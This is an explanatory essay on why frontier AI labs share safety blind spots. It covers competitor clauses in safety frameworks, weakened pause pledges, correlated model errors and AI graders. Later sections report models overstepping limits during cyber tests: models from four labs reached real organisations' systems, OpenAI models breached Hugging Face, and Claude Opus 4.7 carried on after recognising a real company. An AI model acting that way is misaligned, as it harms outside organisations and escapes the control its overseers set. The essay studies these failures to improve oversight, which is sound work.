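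In the banking model, banks choose to lend to the same industry, knowing that it may collapse. Among labs, herding may be more likely to affect which flaws they look for. A lab has a strong commercial reason to find a flaw that only its own model has, because it could lose customers over it. If the lab suspects that all its rivals' models have the same flaw, finding it first could mean an expensive delay while the others continue to sell.

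## What the labs' written safety rules have in common

Labs keep much of their safety reasoning private, but they publish their safety frameworks and date each revision, so anyone can check which lab introduced a rule, which labs later adopted a similar one, and what all of them have left out. Researchers who compared the frameworks found that several labs' rules refer to what their rivals do, and that the frameworks share large gaps.

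### Measuring a model against its rivals

Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to the danger that would exist without it. Labs often find this easier to judge than absolute risk, since catastrophes are rare, but the result depends on what they compare the model with. Suppose some kind of attack had a 1% chance of happening each year with the AI tools of 2023, and a rival's new model has since raised that to 3%. A lab now wants to release an equally capable model, which would bring the total to 3.2%. The two models together would more than triple the 2023 risk, but the lab's own model would raise the current 3% risk by about 7%.

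Anthropic uses a fixed baseline for one of its thresholds. To decide whether a model could help a well-funded team develop a novel biological weapon, Anthropic asks whether the model can replace scarce experts whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. It suggests imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a competitor's release can't shift the baseline.

Other provisions do depend on what competitors do. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in London, examined the frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025 (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, 2025). They found that at least six referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table describes the provisions as they stood that month.

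| Company | When the reference appeared | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones. |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Its adoption of safety measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It dropped this line in September 2025, but may still adjust security levels if comparable public models have weaker security. |
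| Meta | February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download. |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers how much a model adds to public research and existing tools, such as internet search. |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer has a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. |

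The provisions behind the figure of six vary widely in strength. Anthropic and OpenAI had full competitor clauses. Google DeepMind's remaining provision mainly concerns protecting the model from theft. Amazon's may amount to little more than a check on whether a model is more useful to an attacker than a search engine.

Meta's provision, by contrast, changes which models count as dangerous. Suppose five companies offer models that could each help with the same attack. An attacker who lost access to one could use another, so no single model is essential. Under a literal reading of Meta's test, none of the five would be critical, even if withdrawing all of them would prevent the attack. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. If several labs applied it literally, they could all overlook the same danger. That is less likely with OpenAI's clause, because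 a lab that invokes it has already acknowledged the danger.

### What the labs offer in return

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, contained only a narrow exception. The company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor bringing about a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent, and only in consultation with governments. The October 2024 version replaced this with the broader clause. It opens by restating Anthropic's commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, and the exception appears only later in the document.

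Anthropic argued that it would add little to the risk if another developer had already crossed the threshold without equivalent safeguards. It promised that if it lowered its own safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its models, and press the US government to reduce that risk.

OpenAI argued that a careless rival would limit the good its own safeguards could do, but it set stricter conditions than Anthropic. It must "rigorously confirm" that the situation has arisen, announce any adjustment, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim. It must also determine that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, whereas Anthropic's clause was based on the assumption that the added risk would be small.

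The April 2025 revision that introduced OpenAI's clause also changed its basic rule for releases. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model presenting more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). Experts disagreed about the revision as a whole. Some praised its clearer risk categories and its attention to newer threats, such as models that evade safeguards.

The other four companies do not explicitly justify comparing themselves with competitors, according to GovAI. Google DeepMind does argue that some safeguards have little social value unless the whole industry adopts them. None of the frameworks mentions the disadvantage of being stricter than a rival, though Williams and colleagues think companies may have it in mind.

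Labs can reasonably defend such a clause by arguing that an expensive filter on one lab's model may protect nobody if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. GovAI accepts that this is intuitively plausible but notes that the approach is unusual. An airline would struggle to persuade a regulator that it could cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. Biologists do sometimes argue that one more laboratory working with a widely studied virus adds little risk, but they work under strict regulation.

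### Could a lab know that the clause applied?

To use a competitor clause properly, a lab would have to establish that the rival's model has crossed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. GovAI found that the frameworks do not explain how a lab would establish any of this.

Labs struggle to establish even their own models' capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections, although it had not determined whether the model needed them. A lab judging a rival's model may have to rely on published scores from tests it doesn't use, or on the rival's exaggerated marketing claims. If it overestimates the rival's model, it may lower its own safeguards without good reason.

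Comparing safeguards is probably harder, since outsiders can't see many of them. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival depends on getting this comparison right. Suppose Labs A and B both follow OpenAI's rule and both have safeguards worth 80 points out of 100, but each sees only part of the other's and underestimates them by ten points. Lab A thinks Lab B is at 70, so it lowers its own safeguards to 71, believing it is still safer. Lab B then thinks Lab A is at 61 and goes down to 62. Lab A then thinks Lab B is at 52 and goes down to 53. Both labs become steadily less safe while believing they are keeping their promise.

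If the labs had accurate information, the same rule would stop the decline. Neither lab could lower its safeguards below the other's, so both could fall only to the level of the least careful company. OpenAI's requirements for rigorous confirmation and shared evidence might therefore do more to prevent a race to the bottom than its promise to stay ahead.

A lab that judged its rival correctly could still be wrong about total risk. Lowering safeguards adds no risk of deliberate misuse only if attackers already know about the rival's dangerous model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both models together. GovAI considers the last condition unlikely to hold because models have different strengths. The first may not hold either, since a would-be attacker might have an account with the lab that is lowering its safeguards but never have heard of the rival's model.

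The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot gives harmful health advice, the number of people harmed depends partly on how many use it, so a second careless company would harm more people. GovAI gives the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event. A second model with the same chance would roughly double the total risk, even before considering how the two might interact.

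Small increases can also accumulate. If companies treat a rise of up to 10% in total risk as not meaningful, ten decisions at that limit, each measured against the risk level after the previous one, would multiply the risk by about 2.6. Each company could defend its own decision, though none would have approved the combined increase. A fixed baseline, like the 2023 one in Anthropic's biological threshold, would make that increase visible.

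The law may discourage labs from using the clause. A company that identifies a danger, introduces safeguards and then removes them would struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to allow a company to make comparisons with openly available models when deciding how well to protect its own from theft, but GovAI could not tell whether it allows the same for other safeguards.

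### Copying or a shared deadline

Four of the six references to competitors date from February 2025. The Seoul promise explains that timing better than imitation does. Companies had promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, which took place in Paris that month. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were publishing their first frameworks, so their references to competitors appeared at the same time as the rest of their written rules.

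But the deadline does not explain why these companies chose to refer to competitors. Cohere, G42, Naver and xAI also made the Seoul promise, yet GovAI does not list them among the six. The earlier frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such provision, and both companies added one when they revised them.

OpenAI's clause is the one most likely to have been copied. It appeared six months after Anthropic's and two months after the deadline. Both clauses say that the company may relax its safeguards if another developer crosses a threshold without adequate ones, and that it will publicly acknowledge something in return. OpenAI had clearly read Anthropic's policy, which it credits elsewhere in the same document. However, OpenAI's conditions are different and stricter, and a company worried about losing customers to a less careful rival could have thought of the idea independently.

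The other provisions look less like copies. Google DeepMind discusses safeguards that work only if everyone adopts them, Meta considers what a single model makes possible, and Microsoft and Amazon compare a model with tools already available. If these companies had taken the idea from Anthropic, they would probably have repeated some of its reasoning. Competition is a plausible common cause, since each company had a reason not to bind itself to rules that its rivals ignored.

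There is better evidence that labs influenced one another's decisions to have a framework at all. Anthropic (2026) says its policy encouraged others to adopt similar standards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within a few months. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's. Google DeepMind published its own on 17 May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's and just before the Seoul summit. The summit's deadline can't have prompted OpenAI's framework. But Anthropic has an interest in taking the credit, and the other labs may have been responding to other influences. METR was already promoting the idea, and several labs had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023.

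### Points that no lab earns

Researchers need an independent list of what the frameworks should contain to identify what they leave out. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, drew one up for SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit. They adapted 65 criteria from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, weighted each one, and scored twelve companies' frameworks against them. They published their reasoning and supporting passages for each of the 780 scores.

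Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The researchers call this the peer ceiling.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
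| Identification: finding possible dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation: deciding how much risk is too much | 17% | 39% |

The 46% of available points above the ceiling are a rough measure of shared gaps, since even the best framework on each criterion doesn't earn them. A simple calculation suggests that companies fall short in the same places more often than they would by chance. If each of the twelve companies met 18% of the criteria, chosen at random and independently of the others, about 91% of the criteria would be met by at least one company, far more than the actual ceiling of 54%. The comparison is crude because the researchers gave partial marks.

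The twelve companies could have made the same omissions without copying one another, because some criteria are harder to meet than others, and every company will leave out what nobody knows how to do. The ceiling is lowest for risk analysis, where Stelling and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need methods that researchers are still developing.

In governance, by contrast, most companies haven't adopted the good practices that exist. Anthropic scored 75% for having a dedicated executive responsible for risk, a role that dates from its first policy in 2023, but the median score was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. If labs routinely copied one another's rules, somebody would have copied these. Comparisons with competitors, however, spread to six companies within about six months. Companies might well be quicker to adopt a rule that gives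 them more freedom than one that gives somebody the power to object, but two examples don't establish a pattern.

The missing points are also an imperfect measure of shared blind spots, because they depend on the researchers' judgement of what a framework should contain. A practice that works in a nuclear plant may not suit a company that releases several models a year. The researchers acknowledge that the scoring is partly subjective and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

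The scores also describe documents, which may differ from what companies do. A company may do more or less than it promises. In California, it has a financial reason to promise little, because the state can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. A lab may also know about something it has left out, in which case the omission isn't a blind spot. The study is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for shared blind spots than for counting them.

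### What was weak everywhere

Most companies scored close to zero for committing to look for dangers they had not already listed, which is the gap most relevant to blind spots. Their frameworks concentrate on set categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and describe no process for noticing a threat outside them. This fits well with Banerjee's model, in which everyone may overlook the right option.

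Cyberattacks were already on OpenAI's list when one of its models breached Hugging Face in July 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A longer list would therefore not have prevented the failure, but open-ended testing might have, if it had revealed the model's abilities earlier.

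Every company also scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance, which is the most harm it is prepared to accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them. A company that promises an "acceptable" level of risk could go from accepting a one in 100,000 yearly chance of a given disaster to accepting one in 1,000 without changing its framework. It couldn't do this quietly if it had committed to the lower number. Without stated tolerances, outsiders can't easily tell whether labs' standards are falling together.

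For loss of control, most companies described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would apply. Some have since added more. Anthropic's July 2026 policy includes a category for AI systems that could carry out sabotage, for example by manipulating the evidence used to assess their safety. Anthropic promises to report on these systems' tendencies and on how it monitors them. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out sabotage, and it expects, but does not guarantee, that it can make that argument itself.

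### Weaker promises to pause

A promise to stop is the strictest commitment a safety framework can contain, and the one that puts a lab at the greatest disadvantage if rivals carry on. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached dangerous thresholds. Some now make pausing depend on what competitors do.

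The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Only five of the nine had published a safety framework. Anthropic's framework received a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D.

These grades are the opinions of a panel that was not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several members are well known for their concerns about advanced AI. The institute publishes only the average grades, so readers can't tell how far the experts disagreed. The finding about pause pledges is easier to check, because anyone can compare the old and new documents.

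Under its first safety policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever others do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to adopt the industry-wide safeguards on its own.

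Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. This uncertainty weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the highest security standards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

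In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this has not yet happened. So it relaxed its promise because of what rivals might do, and did not claim to have learned from them that the danger was smaller. This fits the rivalry-based theories of imitation better than the information cascade.

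One of the index's reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The retreat may have made later ones easier, but it can't have caused earlier ones, such as the competitor clause OpenAI had introduced ten months before.

### When Anthropic would still wait

The rewrite replaced permission to lower safeguards with conditional promises. These mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

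If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is the only company close to such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary.

These promises do not cover what may be the most likely case, in which several companies are level and at least one is careless or secretive. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. In an April 2026 revision, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, though this does not commit it to pausing.

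Anthropic and OpenAI also differ in what happens when a lab doesn't know enough about its rivals. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival is careless before it lowers its own safeguards, so they stay in place if it can't find out. Anthropic's promise to delay the most powerful models applies only when it has good evidence about its competitors, so without that evidence it has no obligation to wait. Its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons don't depend on rivals. Since labs usually know little about one another's safeguards, this difference could matter more than any other in the wording.

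Another of Anthropic's promises encourages it to copy safer practices. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. In response to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI now requires a monitoring system that samples every token (a word or part of a word) when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to the computing required, Constantin reports. If the system works, outsiders could test Anthropic's promise by watching whether it adopts something comparable.

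### Rules still under revision

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. No replacement seems to have appeared by mid-November. OpenAI applied the existing framework's Critical threshold to Astra in September, as it explains in *Path to Astra*, and gave GPT-6 Cyber the same label in November. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026, doesn't replace the *Preparedness Framework*, since OpenAI (2026) describes the older document as the foundation of its approach. The April 2025 competitor clause therefore appears to remain in force.

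Since rewriting its framework in February 2026, Anthropic has, among other changes, given its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also updated their frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the wording that GovAI quoted from Google DeepMind and Meta in October 2025 may be out of date. SaferAI's scores, published in December 2025, also predate Anthropic's rewrite.

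When labs revise their safety rules often, it is harder to trace copying or notice that a rule has been weakened. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had become weaker without a clear justification, and they argue that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat unless companies record and explain their changes. Anthropic keeps such a record, which is partly why its retreat from its pledge to pause is one of the best documented. A company that explains less may therefore look more consistent than it is.

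### The case for common rules

If labs weaken their rules because they fear rivals will do the same, common rules could help all of them. According to Williams and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading labs founded, has warned that the way companies use marginal risk could lead to "risk creep" and suggested that harmonised practices might help. Companies can already adopt wording from METR's template for free. Anthropic wants to go further and have outside bodies decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. It also wants countries to align their standards of evidence.

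Common reporting would make competitor clauses less dangerous. If every lab measured capabilities the same way and let an auditor inspect its safeguards, Labs A and B in the earlier example would each know the other was at 80 and have no reason to go lower. Matching the best existing practice would also triple the median score in SaferAI's study.

But common rules can also leave labs with the same gaps. A company that matched its peers' best practice on every point would still miss 46% of the marks, and if all twelve companies did so, they would all miss the same ones. The Seoul promise and the European code have already encouraged companies to organise their work around similar lists of dangers. Another shared list would help labs that had overlooked something on it, but it wouldn't help with a danger that nobody had thought to include.

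How much labs should standardize therefore depends on the task. If two labs run independent tests that each miss a flaw 10% of the time, both will miss it only 1% of the time. If a common rule makes them both switch to the same better test, which misses the flaw 5% of the time, each lab becomes more reliable, but the chance that both miss it rises to 5% because they now miss it together. This is a reason to agree on thresholds, minimum safeguards and disclosure requirements while letting each lab search for dangers in its own way. The frameworks do nearly the opposite. They name many of the same dangers, set different thresholds for them, and hardly commit any lab to looking for others.

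## Shared tests, evaluators and AI graders

Labs can miss the same danger even if they don't watch one another's releases, read one another's rules or use the same test. The clearest evidence is an experiment from the 1980s in which programmers who worked separately made many of the same mistakes.

Engineers who build critical systems sometimes have several teams each write their own version of the same program. In this technique, called N-version programming, a computer runs all the versions and acts on the majority's answer. Variants with two programs controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the programs disagreed. The technique works well only if the versions rarely fail together.

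Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether that holds. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program, from the same specification, that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

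The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than one case in a thousand. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

Programs from the two universities also failed on the same cases, so having the same teachers doesn't explain the coincidences. One program from Irvine failed on 97 of the million cases. A program from Virginia failed on 94 of those 97, although it failed on only 0.23% of cases overall.

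### Why separate work fails on the same cases

Some parts of the problem were harder than others. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the computer rounded its numbers, so borderline cases came out wrong. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student forgot one of the two angles that would show it. Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, and the answers were surprisingly similar.

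About half of the faults involved two or more programs, possibly because testing had removed the ordinary slips, which differ from person to person, and left the misconceptions that people tend to share. Labs that fix every obvious flaw before a release could likewise be left with flaws that they tend to share.

If a typical lab misses a particular danger with probability *d*, two labs working separately both miss it with probability *d*². Averaged over all dangers, this probability equals the square of the average *d* plus the variance of *d*. The variance is zero only if every danger is equally hard to find.

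Suppose nine dangers in ten are easy to catch, and labs miss 2% of those but 82% of the hard ones. Each lab then misses 10% of dangers on average. Two labs that never communicate will both miss a given danger 6.8% of the time, compared with 1% if all dangers were equally hard to catch. For four labs the figure is 4.5%, compared with 0.01%. So labs would still miss many of the same dangers if they stopped watching one another.

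Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it. The original paper is cautious about generalizing the result, which concerns one small program. Of the 27 programmers, 21 had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson concluded that extra versions may add less reliability than the theory predicted, not that they are useless.

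More testing may not show whether failures are independent in the systems where this matters most. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high. If two programs each fail once in a million uses and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in a trillion uses, and nobody can run enough tests to check. Labs have a similar problem when estimating how often they would all overlook a catastrophic danger, and they have far fewer cases to learn from.

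Language models have since made it cheap to write many versions of a program, and people are experimenting with the technique again, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). How much this improves reliability will depend partly on whether the models make different mistakes.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so their overall agreement is a poor measure of whether they share weaknesses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

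| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Agreement if models guessed at random | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |

Models from the same company agreed more, but models from different companies could also agree closely. On the Helm leaderboard, a model from Google and one from a smaller company, Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. More accurate models also made more similar errors. Agreement on Helm was 2.2 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company, and about 5.5 points higher when either model was one standard deviation more accurate and the other was of average accuracy.

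Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because people who write exams choose wrong answers that look right. Two models could choose the same wrong answer without having much else in common. A mistake in the answer key would also make two accurate models appear to share an error, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a different measure, which they call CAPA. It compares how much two models agree with how much two independent models of the same accuracy would agree by chance:

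CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, by chance they would both be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they would agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree 91% of the time, CAPA is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Independent models would score zero. The full version also accounts for how confident each model is in each answer.

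Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes coincided. Hard questions explained little of this trend, since similarity was only slightly higher on them. Language models may therefore share mistakes for a different reason than the students did, such as similar training data. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, but Goel and colleagues call their analysis of causes preliminary.

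The models in both studies are well behind those of late 2026, and a multiple-choice exam is not much like a test of whether an AI agent will misbehave, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to today's frontier models. But if the trend has continued, today's models share more of their errors than the studied models did.

### When a model marks the test

A lab that runs thousands of test conversations can't easily have people read them all. It may use a language model to grade them, for example by judging whether each answer would really help somebody make a weapon. The lab then depends on the grader having different weaknesses from the model under test.

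Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to exam questions, without seeing the correct answers. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Controlling for the judged model's accuracy lowered it to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%. On the multiple-choice version, which had an answer key, the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

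Using a grader from another company therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Kim and colleagues explain why with a simpler set-up, in which a judge marks an answer right if it matches the judge's own. Such a judge overrates weaker models because it gives them credit for mistakes it shares. It also underrates stronger models, because it marks their correct answers wrong when its own answers are wrong.

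Which of these errors is dangerous depends on the test. In a test of dangerous knowledge, overrating a weak model only causes unnecessary caution. Underrating a strong model is worse, and a lab's newest model may well be more capable than the model that grades it. If the new model knows something about pathogens that the grader gets wrong, its score will be too low.

In a test of behaviour, the main concern is that the model and the grader make the same mistakes. A model may comply with a harmful request because it fails to recognise the harm, and a grader with the same weakness will pass the answer. If a model gives 100 harmful answers during a test, a grader that misses one in ten at random will leave about ten undetected. But a grader that shares the misconception behind 60 of those answers will miss at least those 60, even if it catches 90% of harmful answers in general. A second grader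 would catch them only if it did not share the misconception.

Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of grader and model against answers known to be correct. This is sensible, but labs will be most tempted to rely on AI graders for work that people find hard to check, where reliable answers are scarcest. Neither study examined the labs' own safety tests, so it is unclear how often this happens in release decisions. It could affect every lab at once, even if each used only its own model as a grader.

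### Testers with several customers

Sharing an outside tester is a more direct common cause of similar safety judgements. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, runs simulated cyberattacks to test what models can do before release. Irregular (2025) named OpenAI and Anthropic as customers, and Meta and Google have used it too. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company, attacks leading models before release to find weaknesses, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

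Governments test several labs' models as well. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber evaluation in July 2026 that included models from OpenAI and another lab. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the three companies agreed in May to give new models to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before deploying them. METR has also worked for more than one lab. It examined OpenAI's Hugging Face breach with Redwood Research, another non-profit, under an arrangement OpenAI (2026) announced. By the end of July, METR was discussing a similar review with Anthropic.

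Labs can also draw on the same test sets. Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 exercises, and has since added CyberGym and ExploitBench. If a widely used set leaves out a skill, several labs may fail to measure it.

Labs have good reasons to share tests and evaluators. Few people can build a realistic simulation of a company's network, and Anthropic says its partners offer more varied tests than it could produce alone. A shared outside tester adds variety to each lab's own evidence, but it also makes the evidence more similar across labs.

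A shared test is valuable as an addition to labs' own tests but risky as a replacement, because the labs then all miss the same flaws. Suppose four labs each have their own test, and each test independently misses a flaw 20% of the time. All four labs then miss it 0.16% of the time. If every lab also uses the same contractor's test, which independently misses the flaw 10% of the time, each lab misses it 2% of the time, and all four miss it 0.016% of the time.

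### One tester's mistake reaches four labs

In 2026, models from four labs gained access to real organisations' systems during tests that Irregular ran. The tests should have taken place entirely inside a simulation.

| Lab | When it became public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three models reached the systems of three organisations, in six runs |
| OpenAI | 4 August | A model gained access to a real website |
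| Meta | 5 August | A model exploited a weakness in another company's service |
| Google | 18 September | A model had entered three companies' systems in May |

Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). After a newspaper report, Google confirmed that its case also arose in an Irregular test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) places all three incidents within Irregular's environment or in interactions with it. OpenAI (2026) traces its case to an Irregular test that was mistakenly connected to the internet.

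The companies describe the fault differently. Anthropic attributes it to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and accepts that both could have checked the connection and the records more carefully. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* treats all the disclosures as one underlying issue that began in a single test scenario, where a fictional company happened to share its name with a real website. OpenAI reports this kind of mix-up, and so does Google, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. But Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios, and only one of them involved the shared name. The unintended internet connection therefore fits all the accounts better than the shared name does.

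Outsiders can't resolve the discrepancy. The Record quotes a critic's complaint that readers couldn't check anything in Irregular's post, which gave no dates and didn't say who was responsible for the repairs. Irregular also had a commercial interest in presenting the matter as one mistake it had already fixed. NPR (2026) reports that Meta would not say what its model had done after it got out.

Even so, this is the best-documented shared blind spot among frontier labs. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April and Google's from May, and Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew of the fault until late July. The labs did not copy one another in leaving the connection open. Each customer could assume that somebody else had made the necessary check, as could the television networks that shared a data supplier on election night in 2000.

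The fault was also hard for any single lab to detect. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs of a hacking test are full of activity that looks like an attack, so an actual attack doesn't stand out. Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed. If an incident happens once in 10,000 runs, a lab that makes 5,000 runs has a 39% chance of recording at least one. Four such labs together have an 86% chance. A tester shared by several labs is well placed to notice a pattern across them, but only if it is looking for one, and it has less reason than anyone else to suspect its own equipment.

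### How the fault came to light

Because AI labs watch one another, one lab's disclosure helped uncover an unnoticed fault that affected several others. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic says this prompted it to start reviewing its own records on 23 July, and it found all three incidents by 24 July. It told Irregular on 27 July, and on 29 July Irregular told OpenAI about the incident involving OpenAI's models.

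Anthropic learned where to look from the OpenAI accident that prompted its search, though the two labs' problems had different causes. OpenAI's models had no direct internet access in their test environment and got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in other software, while Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open. When one lab repeats another's search but examines its own evidence in this way, the copying carries little risk of herding.

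It depends on disclosure, however. Google told the affected companies but made no public announcement. It said none was needed because its safety measures had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). If OpenAI had taken the same view of the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic might not have begun its review when it did.

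The models also responded differently to similar situations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that it had probably reached a real company. A newer internal model stopped when it recognised this, and Google says Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. Anthropic warns against reading much into a few incidents that nobody designed as a comparison, and Google is describing its own model. But the pattern is consistent with a shared fault causing different amounts of harm depending on how each lab trained its model.

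Changing supplier would not have solved the whole problem. In AISI's evaluation that July, models from OpenAI and another lab took unauthorised actions outside the simulated network on 19 occasions, two of which involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had allowed internet access to make the test more realistic, but had not specified how the models could use it. Its monitoring detected the activity within three days of the start. So two testers with different set-ups had taken too little care over what a capable model might do to outsiders during a test, probably because, as Anthropic suggests, an exercise with only fictional targets seems harmless.

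The fix was as widespread as the fault. Semafor reported that by early August, Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tested until it had a new way of containing them. This protected outsiders but made the tests less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Irregular itself says that some scenarios lose much of their value without it. Every customer's results could then understate what its model can do, for the same reason.

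### When labs test each other's models

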